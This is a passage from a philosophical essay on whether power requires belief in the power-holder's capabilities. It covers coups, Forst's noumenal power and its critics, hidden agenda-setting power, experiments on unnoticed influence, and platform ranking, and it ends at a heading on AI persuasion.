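This is because an officer who is just undecided about joining knows fairly well how strong the regime is, but not whether the other officers' estimates are a little higher or lower than his. As far as he can tell, any turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely. If it takes a sixth of the officers to win, the chance that enough will turn out is five-sixths, exactly the 10/12 he needs. If it takes half of them, the chance is only 50%, so he stays in barracks, and so do the others. If the gain from winning were 10 instead of 2, a coup that needed half of them would be just worth joining.

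Each officer in this model still decides by predicting what the others will do, but his predictions follow from the regime's strength and from what everyone stands to win or lose. This result requires the officers' private information to be fairly good compared with what they all know in common. Otherwise, there can again be more than one stable outcome. That may be why a broadcast can have so much influence on the first morning of a coup, when hardly anyone knows what is going on.

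People may not reason as the model assumes. Baker and colleagues mention laboratory experiments that give such models only limited support. In their own data on coups from 1950 to 2021, attempts with broader participation succeeded more often. Of 82 attempts with broad popular support, 71 succeeded, while all 198 that they classify as narrow conspiracies failed. A little over half of the remaining 559 succeeded. The failure of every conspiracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers may be more likely to call a plot a conspiracy if it never develops further.

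So beliefs about what other people will do decide most coups. Capability limits when those beliefs matter and determines whose actions are worth predicting. Much of the evidence behind the beliefs also depends on capability. Plotters need soldiers to take a radio station, and Erdoğan could show that he was still free only because the plotters had not captured him.

The necessity claim holds for an officer who expects his colleagues to obey the president, just as it does for guards who fear each other. But the officer doesn't have to think that the president is clever, brave or rich, or that anyone else thinks so. If nearly all the officers expect their colleagues to obey, they obey, and the expectation comes true, as in Menge's account.

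Such expectations aren't always tested, though. In 1991 the Soviet plotters thought their troops would refuse to attack the parliament, so they never gave the order. If the troops would have obeyed, the plotters had the power to take the building without knowing it.

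## Power as giving others reasons: Forst and his critics

*Noumenal Power* (Forst 2015) argues that power always works by changing the reasons people accept. An officer who joins a coup, a guard who fears the other guards and a shopkeeper who pays protection money all act on something they see as a reason, and Rainer Forst thinks the same is true of everyone over whom anyone exercises power. His is the most developed recent theory that places power in the minds of its subjects, and it covers teaching, seduction and lies as well as threats and governments.

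"Noumenal" comes from the Greek *nous*, meaning mind or thought. Forst uses it in a more ordinary sense than Immanuel Kant, for whom a noumenon was a thing as it is in itself, which nobody can know directly. Forst borrows the phrase "space of reasons" from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who used it for the realm in which people justify what they say. Forst thinks we can explain an exercise of power only by giving the reasons of the person subject to it. We don't need a man's reasons to explain how a gust of wind blew him across a square, but we do need them if he leaves because he has heard that soldiers are coming.

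Forst defines power as a capacity to motivate people. A has power over B if A can move B to think or act in a way that B otherwise wouldn't. Forst acknowledges that this is close to Dahl's definition, but Dahl was interested in how much A changes B's behaviour, and Forst adds a condition about how A changes it. A has to affect what B sees as a reason, and B has to respond as A intended. If B responds in a way A didn't intend, Forst calls it influence and not an exercise of power.

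The reasons only have to seem good enough to the person who acts on them. Forst often calls them "justifications", which has misled some of his readers, but this is all he means by the word. A sound argument, a superstition and a gun can all give someone such a reason. So a good teacher and a kidnapper can both have power in Forst's sense, and he isn't praising or condemning either of them. The two sides can also have different reasons, as when a kidnapper wants money and the family pay him because they want their daughter back.

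### The tank, the kidnapper and the handcuffs

Suppose a tank rolls into a square full of people. They may welcome it as a liberator, fear it, or see it as an enemy they no longer fear. In the last case, Forst says, the tank still has physical force over the crowd but has lost its power over them. We can tell these cases apart only by knowing what the people think, not by inspecting the tank.

Forst's kidnapper loses power in the same way. While the family take his threat seriously, he can get them to collect the ransom, and while his captive is afraid of him, he can get her to keep quiet. If the family refuse to pay and the captive laughs at him, his power is gone. He can still kill her, but that wouldn't get him the ransom, and Forst regards it as a sign that he has lost power. In *Noumenal power revisited*, a reply to seven critics, Forst (2018) adds that such a kidnapper may kill his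 captive to cover his tracks, though he had hoped to avoid killing her.

Forst's third example is a person who is handcuffed and carried away. The police exercise power over a protester if they order her to leave and she walks off, but if they carry her off, they only use force, because she hasn't acted. Forst accepts that violence usually affects people's minds too, since other protesters may see what happened to her and choose to leave. So he denies only that the carrying itself, apart from its effect on anyone's thoughts, is an exercise of power.

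Forst is right that threats and handcuffs work differently, as Schelling's distinction between coercion and brute force already showed, but it is less clear that only threats are power. Bajaj and Rossi (2018) object in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification* that, on Forst's view, a state that jails you for breaking its laws is reacting to a failure of its power, not exercising power over you. The threat of jail did fail to deter you, but a state that can put anyone it likes in a cell still seems to have a great deal of power over its citizens, including those it has already jailed.

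A broader definition would avoid this. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which she can voluntarily determine whether it happens. The police can determine whether the protester stays in the square, so they have power over that outcome whether she walks away or they carry her. Forst objects that cutting down a tree would then be an exercise of power too. He wants to understand social power, which exists only between free agents, and he thinks German makes this easier because it has separate words, such as *Macht* for power and *Gewalt* for violence. But he doesn't generally object to using "power" for physical force, as in "horsepower", so this part of the dispute is largely about words. *Power and normativity* (2024) also disagrees with Forst about force and violence, and returns to a definition like Dahl's.

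### The argument step by step

Bajaj and Rossi set out Forst's argument as a series of numbered steps. A slightly different version, which starts from his definition, goes like this:

1. You have power over someone only if you can get her to think or do something that she otherwise wouldn't have.
2. She thinks or does something, as opposed to having something happen to her, only if a reason moves her.
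3. A reason can move her only if she recognises it.
4. To recognise a reason is to see a justification for what she is about to think or do.
5. So you have power over someone only if you can get her to see such a justification.

Premise 1 leaves out power over what people can choose. Suppose a man locks his sister in her room so that she will miss a family meeting about a will. The locked door gives her a reason to stop pulling on the handle, but she will miss the meeting whether or not she accepts that reason. By Forst's definition, her brother has used force and not power. Now suppose that he instead deletes the email inviting her to the meeting. Forst says in a footnote that withholding important information to steer someone is an exercise of power. His theory therefore counts deleting the invitation as power but not locking the door, because only the deletion works on the sister's mind.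 This is a strange place to draw the line, since both methods get the brother the same result for the same purpose.

Premise 2 is true of most deliberate actions, but it is doubtful for thoughts. An advertiser can get a tune stuck in your head all afternoon without giving you any reason to think of it. Forst could reply that the advertiser has power over you only if you buy the product, but his definition mentions thinking as well as doing. The premise is also doubtful for some actions, since a man who turns round when a police officer shouts at him may do so before any reason occurs to him.

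Premise 3 is almost true by definition, since facts that someone has never heard of can't affect what she decides. But it is about when a reason moves somebody, and Forst sometimes writes as if it were about when somebody has power. He defines power as a capacity, which conflicts with his claim that "power exists only when there is such acceptance". Suppose a journalist has a photograph that would make a minister resign but hasn't shown it to anyone. She has the capacity to motivate him to resign, so by Forst's definition she already has power over him, even though he hasn't accepted any reason and may never have heard of her. She needs him to accept one only when she uses the photograph.

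The same goes for the kidnapper. If the family think he is bluffing, but a recording of their daughter's voice would convince them, he still has the capacity to make them pay. He has lost it only if nothing he could do would work. Forst would do better to say that exercising power requires acceptance, while having it requires only the ability to bring that acceptance about. His theory would then be a capacity account of having power, and only the exercise of power would depend on other people's minds.

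Bajaj and Rossi reject premise 4. They say that a man who obeys a ruler because he fears her secret police recognises a reason to obey but has no justification in Forst's sense. This objection seems to fail, because Forst says that people can see a threat, or even a gun, as a justification for what they do. The man only needs to think that staying out of prison justifies obeying the ruler, not that anything justifies her power.

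Even so, premise 4 is too strong. Someone trying to give up smoking may take a cigarette from a friend while thinking she has no good enough reason to. Her reason is that she wants it, but she doesn't see that as a justification. Her friend has still got her to smoke. The argument would survive this case if premise 4 required only that she act on some reason, however bad she thinks it is.

### Trivial or false

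Forst's remaining claim is that exercising power means getting people to act on reasons. Besch argues that this is either too weak to be interesting or too strong to be true, depending on what Forst means by giving someone a reason.

If Forst means only that power affects people's minds, motives or reasons, then calling it noumenal is trivial, because many other things do the same. As Besch points out, even strawberries do, since a tasty enough dessert gives you a reason to eat more of it. An intriguing rock face likewise gives a climber a reason to climb it. But strawberries don't have power in the sense that interests political theorists. So if Forst also means that being noumenal distinguishes power from other things, his claim is false.

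Forst doesn't mean that power-holders have to argue with people or explain themselves, although some of his language suggests it. That claim would be obviously false, because a robber with a gun needn't explain anything.

The most promising reading is in between. A power-holder gives you a reason if anything she does leads you to act on a reason of your own. That reason consists of something you want and a belief that a certain action is a way to get it, which is how the American philosopher Donald Davidson analysed the reasons behind intentional actions. Besch notes that smiles, bribes, torture and spiked drinks can then all count as ways of giving reasons. This claim isn't trivial, but it implies that people always comply with power intentionally, which Besch thinks is false.

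He imagines a ruler who wants to keep the villagers off the streets after midnight but doesn't want them to know it. The ruler could persuade each of them separately to stay at home. Instead, he secretly puts a drug in the village's water supply. By midnight everyone is at home asleep, and no one is doing anything intentionally.

Besch calls this indirect compliance, because the villagers' behaviour fits the ruler's aims without their intending it to. They also comply by omission, since he only wanted them not to do something. Whether such compliance is enough depends on what the power-holder wants. A drill sergeant who wants to teach recruits obedience needs them to follow his orders on purpose. An official who wants people not to speed may be just as happy with a driver who keeps to the limit without thinking about it.

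Forst could reply that the ruler has used force on the villagers, not power. Besch finds this implausible, because the ruler set out to control them and succeeded. If he had needed to reason with them, he would have had less power. That is a good point, but Forst can consistently classify the drug as force, along with handcuffs. So the case will mainly persuade people who already thought Forst was wrong about handcuffs.

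Forst's own footnote about withheld information raises more problems for his account. Suppose a manager hides the fact that a rival firm is hiring, and an employee who would have applied stays where she is. She complies by omission, since she doesn't know there is a job to apply for. The manager uses no drug or lock, and Forst explicitly counts this sort of case as power. But it's hard to say what reason the manager has given her. She already had her reasons for coming to work, and he has only hidden a reason to leave.

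Forst also describes power as the ability to "seal off" the space of reasons, which fits the manager well. But if sealing it off is enough, power requires only that the target's reasons differ from what they would have been, in the way the power-holder intended. She need not recognise a reason that somebody has given her. This theory is more plausible and covers the clerk who quietly drops a proposal from a committee's agenda. However, it makes the line between power and force harder to defend, because the drugged villagers also lack the reasons they would otherwise have had at midnight.

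Besch concludes that power exercised through reasons is only one kind of power. It is a very common kind, which is probably why Forst's claim seems plausible at first.

### Lukes: power without effort or awareness

Lukes (2018), in *Noumenal power*, objects that Forst pays too much attention to power that somebody intentionally exercises. A bureaucrat may get his way without doing anything, because people defer to his rank and try to guess what he wants. Forst replies that if the bureaucrat knows this and relies on it, he is exercising power simply by keeping up his position. If the bureaucrat doesn't know this is happening, Forst adds, he still has power but isn't exercising it.

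This answer is sensible, and it fits what Forst says about offices and roles. A priest, an army officer or an employer can draw on a recognised standing, which Forst calls "noumenal capital", so he doesn't have to justify every instruction. Forst says that people who hold high positions but whom nobody takes seriously lack this kind of power. Some of the dispute about intention continues, though. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) defends a kind of power that doesn't operate through the power-holder's intentional actions.

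Lukes's other main objection is that a lot of power bypasses people's awareness. It may work through their emotions, inferences they don't notice making, or ideas they have never thought to question. Forst replies that emotions are about something. People whom fascist propaganda has filled with hatred know whom they hate and can tell some story about why, even if they don't know the deeper causes. Likewise, you may act on a stereotype without knowing how you came to hold it. Forst says that some kinds of power produce reasons "not by reasoning but by working on our reasoning".

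So for Forst, the reason you act on has to be yours, but you needn't know how you got it or from whom. That seems right about many cases, such as a child who grows up with her parents' prejudices. But Besch points out that Forst has to weaken his original claim to make room for unconscious influence. Forst began by saying that people subject to power act because they see a justification for acting, and he ends up saying only that they act intentionally. Besch calls the two positions incoherent, but we could also see the second as a retreat to a claim that is easier to defend.

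### Kettner's ghost

The philosopher Matthias Kettner takes an example from Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*, in which Effi's husband, Innstetten, uses her fear of ghosts to control her. Kettner thinks this power works through fear, not reasons, so it counts against Forst. Forst replies that it is a perfect example of his theory, because Effi is afraid of something in particular, and this fear gives her further reasons to behave as Innstetten wants.

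Forst has the stronger position in this exchange, since people who avoid a room because they think it is haunted do have a reason for avoiding it. But Kettner also complains that Forst reduces the noumenal to the "final common pathway" of every means of exercising power: whatever one person does to get another to act, it will go through the other's mind at the end. Forst answers that Kettner can't accuse him of being both too rationalistic and too superficial. Kettner could reply, much as Besch does, that the theory is too rationalistic if "reasons" means arguments and too superficial if it means whatever is in people's heads when they act.

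Forst's better answer is that his theory is only meant to begin an analysis. Once we know that a wife obeys her husband for some reason, we can ask whether that reason is love, religion, fear, convention or despair, each of which would take a different kind of criticism to change. These questions are useful, but someone who thinks that power over others also includes physical constraints, such as locked doors, could ask them too.

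### Hayward's mortgages

The political theorist Clarissa Hayward argues in *On structural power* (2018) that social structures affect what people do both through their thinking and independently of it. In an example that Forst discusses at length, the US Federal Housing Administration steered public investment into neighbourhoods where only white people could live. A white buyer who wanted a government-backed mortgage had to buy in one of them, and by doing so he helped to keep the policy going even if he rejected the racist ideas behind it.

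Forst replies that this buyer still acted on beliefs. He may have thought that nobody could change the system, that house prices followed economic laws, or just that his children would go to a better school. Forst is right that an incentive can't affect people who don't know about it or don't care about what it offers. He also suspects that many buyers were less free of racism than Hayward suggests. But he admits in *Noumenal Power* that nobody can observe which reasons actually move other people, so this suspicion would be hard to confirm.

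The reply works less well for a Black family that wanted to live in one of these neighbourhoods. They might have understood the policy, rejected every argument for it and applied for a mortgage anyway, and they still wouldn't have got the house. A refusal would have given them a reason to look elsewhere, but it would have kept them out whether or not they accepted that reason.

Forst could say that the policy kept them out only because officials, lenders and sellers accepted reasons for following it. That is true, and it repeats the old argument about rulers and their helpers. But Forst defines power in terms of the reasons of the people subject to it, and here the reasons that mattered were those of the people who carried out the policy.

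### Accepting a reason without believing in a capability

Forst locates power in people's minds, since he thinks the target has to accept some reason. That reason can be about anything, so on his view you can have power over people who don't think you are powerful.

Suppose a landlord wants his tenant to move out. He could threaten to cut off the heating, which will work only if she thinks he is able and willing to do it. Forst remarks that "credible" comes from *credere*, the Latin for "believe", and threats do depend closely on beliefs about capability. The landlord could also offer her $2,000 to leave, but she has to believe that he has the money and will pay. Or he could send her an unsigned letter pointing out that rents are lower across the river. She can look up the rents herself, so it doesn't matter who wrote the letter or whether she trusts him.

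Finally, the landlord could let some mice into her kitchen at night. She sees the mice, decides she can't live with them and moves out. He has motivated her to do something she otherwise wouldn't have done, by giving her a reason that she accepts and that works as he intended, which is all Forst requires. But she has no belief about what the landlord can do to her, and may even think he is unable to keep mice out of his own building.

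A defender of the necessity claim might argue that persuasion always involves a belief about the persuader's capabilities. Even the driver who turned back at the stranger's warning must have thought that the stranger had been able to see the bridge, which is in a thin sense a belief about what the stranger can do. But this defence doesn't apply to the case of the mice, because the tenant doesn't know that anyone is trying to tell her anything.

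Forst says that a good teacher exercises power over you when you trust her word and she wants you to accept what she says, though Lukes disagrees. Suppose she tells a class that there are infinitely many prime numbers. One pupil believes it because he thinks she is good at mathematics. Another believes it after working through the proof on the board, and would have believed it whoever had written the proof. By Forst's definition, she has exercised power over both pupils, but only her power over the first depended on his belief in her ability.

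Forst's tank example shows that people can believe in a capability without accepting it as a reason to obey. The crowd can see that the tank could crush them. They may have stopped fearing it because they doubt that the crew is willing to fire. Or they may stay even though they expect the crew to fire, because the revolution now matters more to them than their lives. People give in to a threat when *p* × *H* > *c*, and in this second case the crowd thinks death is as likely (*p*) and as bad (*H*) as before, but *c*, what they would lose by going home, has risen. The government has then lost its power over them, in Forst's sense, although they think it is as capable of killing them as before.

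Believing in someone's capabilities can even weaken their power. If the tenant discovered that her landlord was clever, patient and prepared to do almost anything to get her out, she would be more likely to wonder where the mice had come from, and might then buy some traps and stay.

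## Power that its subjects do not know about

The tenant who moves out because of the mice does not know that her landlord put them there. On a capacity account, the landlord can still have power over her, since abilities in general can go unrecognised.

Peter Morriss gave a version of this view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). He treats power as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if it never breaks, and a person can have power all her life without using it. Equating power with its use is the "exercise fallacy". Morriss also warns against the "vehicle fallacy", which confuses power with the resources that give rise to it. For example, whisky can make you drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the power to make you drunk.

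Dowding (2008) replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* that the second mistake isn't a mistake if we measure resources relative to what other people have. Having $1,000 gives you a lot of influence in a village where everybody else has $10, and almost none at an auction full of millionaires. This is good advice about measurement. But to find out what the money is worth in each place, we have to ask what its owner could get people to do with it, which is the ability Morriss meant.

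Morriss also separates ability from "ableness", which is what you can do in your actual circumstances. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still has the ability to play, but she isn't able to play there. A capacity theorist can use this distinction to describe the disbelieved robber. He has the ability to rob people by threatening them, since his threats would work on most victims, but he isn't able to rob this one. Other people's beliefs sometimes help determine what you are able to do, but according to the necessity claim, their belief in your capabilities always does.

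### A secret veto and an unseen agenda

Suppose a town's charter lets the archivist cancel any decision of the council within a week. He has read the charter, but nobody else has read that page for fifty years. The council has three members, who decide by majority and are each equally likely to vote yes or no. The archivist wants a certain proposal to fail.

The councillors can vote in eight ways. In four of them the proposal fails anyway, and in the other four it passes and the archivist can cancel it. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whose analysis Lukes and Haglund discuss, uses "luck" for your chance of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying raises that chance. The archivist has a luck of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 0.5, and neither figure depends on what the councillors believe about him.

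If the archivist happens to agree with the council for twenty years, he will have no reason to use his veto. A researcher who studies the council's decisions, as Dahl recommended, will find no case in which the archivist got his way against anybody, even though he could have stopped any of those decisions.

A defender of the necessity claim can point out that the councillors will have to hear about the veto when its holder uses it. If they call the charter obsolete and carry on, the veto was worthless all along. So this veto depends on what they would accept if he showed them the charter, though not on what they believe now. Some vetoes don't require even that acceptance. An engineer who controls a hidden valve can keep the town's new fountain dry for years, and the council may think the plumbing is faulty.

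The council's secretary also has some power that nobody has noticed. There is money for a park, a library or a pool, and the members rank them as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Pool |
| Bob | Library | Pool | Park |
| Carla | Pool | Park | Library |

The council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one. The park beats the library by two votes to one, the library beats the pool, and the pool beats the park. So the option left for the second vote will win, and the secretary decides which one that is. If she would otherwise have chosen the order at random, leaving the pool for the second vote raises its chance of winning from one in three to certainty. By Dahl's measure, her power over the result is about 0.67.

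The councillors know that the secretary sets the order, but they think it is a formality. If Ann realized that the order affects the result, she could vote for the library instead of the park in the first round. The library would then beat the park and then the pool, and Ann would get her second choice instead of her third. So the secretary's power depends on Ann not believing in it, which is the opposite of what the necessity claim requires.

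Some power works quietly without being hidden in this way. Lukes discusses a study by the political scientist Matthew Crenson of why some American cities were slow to act on air pollution. East Chicago, Indiana, passed controls in 1949, but neighbouring Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary was slow because it depended on one company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, although the company did very little. Unlike the secretary's power, which would work less well if people believed in it, U.S. Steel's power was unexercised, or nearly unexercised, and worked because people believed in it.

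### Shaping what people want

The secretary leaves the councillors' preferences as they are. Lukes thinks that a power-holder can also change what people want, so that they never object. In *Power: A Radical View* (2005), an enlarged edition of his 1974 book, he calls this the third dimension of power. The first is winning open disagreements, which Dahl studied, and the second is keeping issues off the agenda.

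In Steven Lukes's third dimension of power, people accept their place because they can't imagine an alternative, think it natural, or value it. One of his examples is John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian women, whose upbringing taught them to see their subjection as natural. They might not have known where this view came from.

In the original book, Lukes defined power as affecting someone against her interests. In 2005 he called this a mistake, because power is "a capacity not the exercise of that capacity" and because powerful people can also serve others' interests. His revised view, which treats domination as one kind of power, is close to Morriss's.

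Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, had already objected to this kind of theory. He argued that if researchers can decide what people's real interests are, they can accuse anyone who disagrees of "false class consciousness", and no evidence will ever count against them. The anthropologist James Scott doubts that the third dimension matters much, because he thinks dominated people are always resisting, though often in secret. The philosopher Jon Elster denies that rulers can produce willing compliance in this way.

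Polsby's objection is serious for claims about real interests, but we can often test whether somebody is shaping what people want without deciding what they ought to want. Suppose a mining company owns the only newspaper in one town and keeps reports of lung disease out of it. The next town has similar mines and just as much disease, but an independent paper reports it. If people in the first town rarely ask for cleaner mines and people in the second often do, that is some evidence that the company has influenced what its neighbours want. The evidence would be stronger if people in the first town started asking soon after the company sold the paper. Scott's objection is also partly testable, since people who were only pretending to be content should complain when they think it is safe.

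The third dimension works through beliefs, but most of them are not about the power-holder's capabilities, so they don't support the claim that power requires such beliefs. A miner can think that dust is harmless, and trust the newspaper, without knowing who owns it or thinking that the owner can do anything to him. The main exception is somebody who accepts his place because he thinks the people above him are too strong to challenge. Their power does depend on his belief in their capabilities, even if he has never asked where that belief came from.

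### Power that nobody at all recognises

The archivist and the secretary at least know what they can do. In her 2023 book *Nonideal Social Ontology*, the philosopher Åsa Burman argues that some social facts and forms of power are "opaque, or invisible, to all parties". Economic class is one of her main examples.

Suppose the banks in a town lend only to people who can offer a house as security. The children of homeowners can start businesses, and twenty years later they employ most of the others. Everyone in the town, including the employers, attributes this to hard work. Homeowning families can decide who works for whom, but nobody has noticed this.

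If this is possible, it is another counterexample to the identity claim. Searle could reply that the town's power still rests on things people recognise, such as ownership, debts and contracts, and that loans and employers could not exist unless people collectively accepted these. That is true, but he would still be granting that people can be unaware of the power itself. They can accept each of the rules without seeing the power the rules create together, much as a country can be in a recession before any economist has noticed.

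Burman also thinks that theories like Searle's concentrate too much on "deontic" power, which consists of rights and duties. She adds "telic" power, which comes from how people measure up to an ideal. For example, a tall man with a deep voice may get more attention in meetings because he fits his colleagues' idea of a leader, which they may not know they have. This kind of power depends on how other people see him, so it is a poor example of power that is independent of other minds. But his colleagues needn't think he is powerful, and he may believe they listen because he is right.

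### Two experiments

Psychologists and sociologists have produced unnoticed influence in the laboratory. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Joseph Sidowski and his colleagues put two people who did not know of each other's existence in separate rooms. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) describes the set-up. Each participant had an electrode on one hand, two buttons and a display that showed a score, and tried to collect points and avoid shocks. One button gave the other participant points, and the second gave them a painful shock. Neither button affected the person who pressed it.

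Later researchers mostly replaced the shocks with lost points. In a typical study, after 200 rounds, participants were pressing the rewarding button about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random pressing. A few pairs ended up rewarding each other on every round. Interviews afterwards confirmed that they hadn't guessed anyone else was involved.

The usual explanation is that people tend to repeat a choice after a reward and change it after a punishment. If both participants followed this rule strictly, there would be three possibilities:

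- If both press the rewarding button, both repeat it, and they go on rewarding each other.
- If both press the punishing button, both switch, and they reward each other from the next round.
- If one rewards and the other punishes, the one who got the shock switches to punishing and the one who got the points carries on punishing. Both then get a shock, and both switch to rewarding.

So they would be rewarding each other by the third round. Real people take far longer. Simulations by Colman and colleagues suggest that people follow the rule loosely, and depart from it less often after a reward than after a punishment.

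Each participant therefore affected both what happened to the other and what the other did. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a man repeats his last choice 80% of the time after a reward and 50% of the time after a shock. The woman in the other room then has a power of 0.3, by Dahl's measure, over whether he presses the same button again. He doesn't know that she exists, so he can't have beliefs about her capabilities.

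In 1957 Sidowski told some participants that they and a person in another room controlled each other's shocks and points. These participants rewarded each other no more often than those who were not told, though a 1962 study by other researchers found a small increase. Believing in the other person's power made little difference here, perhaps because nobody told the participants which button did what, so they had no obvious way to bargain or retaliate.

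The experiment is better evidence of unnoticed influence than of unnoticed power, because the participants couldn't use their influence on purpose. We wouldn't normally say that someone who doesn't know a safe's combination has the power to open it, even though in a thin sense anyone who can turn the dial can. A small change to the experiment would let one participant use her influence on purpose. Suppose the experimenter tells the woman everything and the man nothing, and he follows the rule strictly. She can work out which button he will press next from what he pressed last and whether she rewarded him for it. If she gives him a shock when he is about to punish her and points when he is about to reward her, she can have him rewarding her by the third round and keep him doing so as long as she likes, while he thinks that he has found the right button.

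In *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978), the American sociologists Karen Cook and Richard Emerson had participants bargain with one another in networks that gave some of them better opportunities to trade than others. The better-placed traders got better terms because of their position, even though they didn't know the shape of the network, where they were in it, or how much power their position gave them.

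Suppose Dora can trade with three people, each of whom can trade only with her. A trade creates $24 for the two of them to divide, and she can make only one trade per round. At first everyone proposes an equal split, so Dora picks someone and gets $12, and the other two get nothing. In the next round, those two offer her $14. Whoever misses out then offers $16, and so on, until Dora is taking nearly all the money. She only has to accept the best offer each round, and she may conclude that she is good at bargaining. Her partners lower their demands because they don't want to miss out again. They needn't think that Dora is powerful, or know that she has other partners.

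Cook and Emerson also found that concerns about fairness and commitments to regular partners held people back from using their power. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men. Concerns about fairness can restrain Dora only if she realises she is doing better than the others, so telling everyone, including Dora, about her advantage might well reduce it.

### Platforms that rank what people see

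In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies a capacity account of power to search engines, social media and other systems that connect people. He defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. A platform can ruin a business by moving it down the search results, influence what users believe by choosing what they read, and remove options altogether. In Meta's virtual world, for example, a boundary around each user's avatar makes it impossible for other avatars to grope it. Unlike a rule against groping, the boundary works without anyone having to obey it.

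Ranking works differently, because the user can always scroll down. Suppose that 30% of users open a certain post if it is at the top of their feed, and 1% open it if it is fiftieth. By moving the post from fiftieth place to the top for a million users, the company gains 290,000 readers, which is a power of 0.29 over each user. A user who thinks her feed shows the newest posts first is as likely to open the post as anyone else. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on ways to let people control their own feeds, notes that some users are unaware that an algorithm selects what they see. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that rank influenced participants' engagement with posts without their awareness.

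Users may open the top post because it is in front of them, as shoppers buy what is at eye level without having any opinion of the shopkeeper. A defender of the necessity claim could say that users open it because they trust the platform to put good things first, and this is probably true of some users. AI writing assistants that shift their users' opinions may be another example of influence that doesn't need to be noticed.

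Users who know about the ranking can respond to it. *PILOT* mentions people who form their own theories about the algorithm and change their behaviour to influence it. *The Ranking Effect* recommends that platforms explain their rankings, but adds that researchers have not yet tested whether this would reduce the effect. Explanations may not help much, since people can know that a supermarket puts the expensive cereal at eye level and still buy it.

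Lazar thinks this power is new in combining reach with control. Laws and languages shape millions of lives, but no one person can easily change them. Mark Zuckerberg could decide to make Facebook's News Feed spread less politically polarising material, and the change affected vast numbers of users without needing their agreement.

### Whether an unintended effect is power

One might object that many unnoticed effects on other people are not power. We don't say that a man has power over his neighbours because his cough keeps them awake. Forst would call that influence. Dowding similarly defines social power as the ability to *deliberately* change other people's incentives. He calls people lucky when they get what they want without having to act, and systematically lucky when this happens because of how society works. His example is capitalists in a democracy, who get what they want without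 acting because governments that want to win the next election avoid moving to socialism.

Lukes and Haglund reply that power needn't be strategic. Capitalists constrain governments just by carrying on their normal business, since a government's chances of re-election depend on how capitalists invest. Their position isn't fated either, because Scandinavian countries, among others, have made political choices that leave capitalists with less power.

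Dowding himself suggests a good test of whether capitalists are powerful or merely lucky, which is whether they could respond if a government turned against them. But this tests their abilities rather than their intentions. By that test, capitalists may have a great deal of power that they rarely need to use, and so may the archivist.

The objection is more convincing when the effect is purely accidental. Colman and colleagues imagine a father, Alf, who gives his son either raisins or cheese sticks to take to school. The boy shares them with a girl who is allergic to cheese, and Alf has never heard of her. His choice determines whether she gets ill, but it would be strange to say that he has power over her mother, Beth. Now suppose that Alf finds out about the allergy and hates Beth. He can make her daughter ill whenever he likes, and he has an alarming power over the family even if Beth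 never learns where the cheese comes from.

The two cases differ in what Alf knows, while Beth is ignorant in both. So even if power requires some control by the power-holder, it doesn't follow that the target has to know about it. The secretary, for example, intends to get her pool. Control doesn't always require knowing that you have power, either. Dora is trying to get good terms and her position lets her get them, though she couldn't explain why. Ranking systems are a mixed case. A company may use one to keep people on its site longer and also make the electorate more divided, and Lazar says such results are often unintended. The company's ability to keep people on the site is clearly power, but its effect on the electorate becomes power in Dowding's sense only if the company learns how to steer it.

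### Whether a position is power without cooperation

People who think rulers depend on their helpers will object that a position gives no power by itself. The secretary can choose the order of the votes only while the councillors follow her agenda, and Dora's advantage disappears if her partners stop trading. Even Zuckerberg needs engineers to change the code and users to keep coming back.

Cooperation, however, doesn't have to involve a belief in the power-holder's capabilities. Dora's partners keep trading because they want the money. The councillors follow the agenda because that is how meetings work. They do have to believe that the agenda is a formality, and this belief is false. Hidden power may therefore be easier to lose than open power in one respect, since people who discover it can stop cooperating. A robber with a loaded gun doesn't lose his power when his victim finds out about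 the gun, but councillors who learned that the agenda mattered could start drawing the order from a hat.

Menge, who thinks that power depends on people's pretending it already exists, has a more general doubt about how social scientists often use power to explain things as different as wars, wages and who runs a city. Menge argues that this would make sense only if power were a stable causal capacity, one that tends to produce its characteristic effect in a wide range of conditions. Aspirin, for example, tends to relieve headaches in most people, and it keeps that capacity even when something interferes with it.

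He asks what could give people such a capacity over others. A robber can win once by force, but he needs followers to be sure of winning again. Resources are useful only while other people let you use them. Collective acceptance is no more stable. If it rests on false beliefs, somebody has to maintain them, and if it rests on good reasons, those reasons may stop applying. For example, workers who own their company may stop accepting their boss's directions when they get better offers elsewhere.

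Menge also imagines a boss whose decisions to fire people take effect only because everyone adores her and can't bear to see her sad. She can get her staff to work late, but we can infer very little about other bosses from this. He concludes that "power" is shorthand for many local arrangements, which people have to keep renewing.

Morriss agrees with part of this. He thinks that people's powers rest on causes too varied for a general theory, and that calling something a power doesn't explain how it works. Saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has the power to do so explains little. Menge thinks Morriss overstates this last point, since it can be informative to learn that a glass broke because it was fragile. But neither denies that people have particular abilities to affect others. Menge accepts that the adored boss has such abilities, and that theories of how power works in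 one kind of society may be useful.

That is enough for a capacity account of what power is, though it will disappoint anyone who hoped power would play the role in social science that energy plays in physics. A disposition can depend on conditions and still be real. Dowding remarks that a scientific definition of fragility would be relative to temperature, and we can likewise say that the boss has power as long as her colleagues adore her. The same disposition can also have different causes in different cases. It is useful to know that cyanide and carbon monoxide are both poisons, even though cyanide stops cells from using oxygen and carbon monoxide stops blood from carrying it.

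Menge's argument doesn't help belief-based accounts either. If power had to be stable, other people's belief in it would usually be a worse basis for it than a gun or a place in a network, because belief can change overnight. Menge considers the objection that a threat only needs to be believed. He answers that we still have to explain why people reliably believe it, which leads back to what the threatener can actually do. If a victim believes a threat by pure luck, Menge doesn't think the threatener has power, even if he gets the victim's wallet.

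## AI persuasion: beliefs about who is speaking and why

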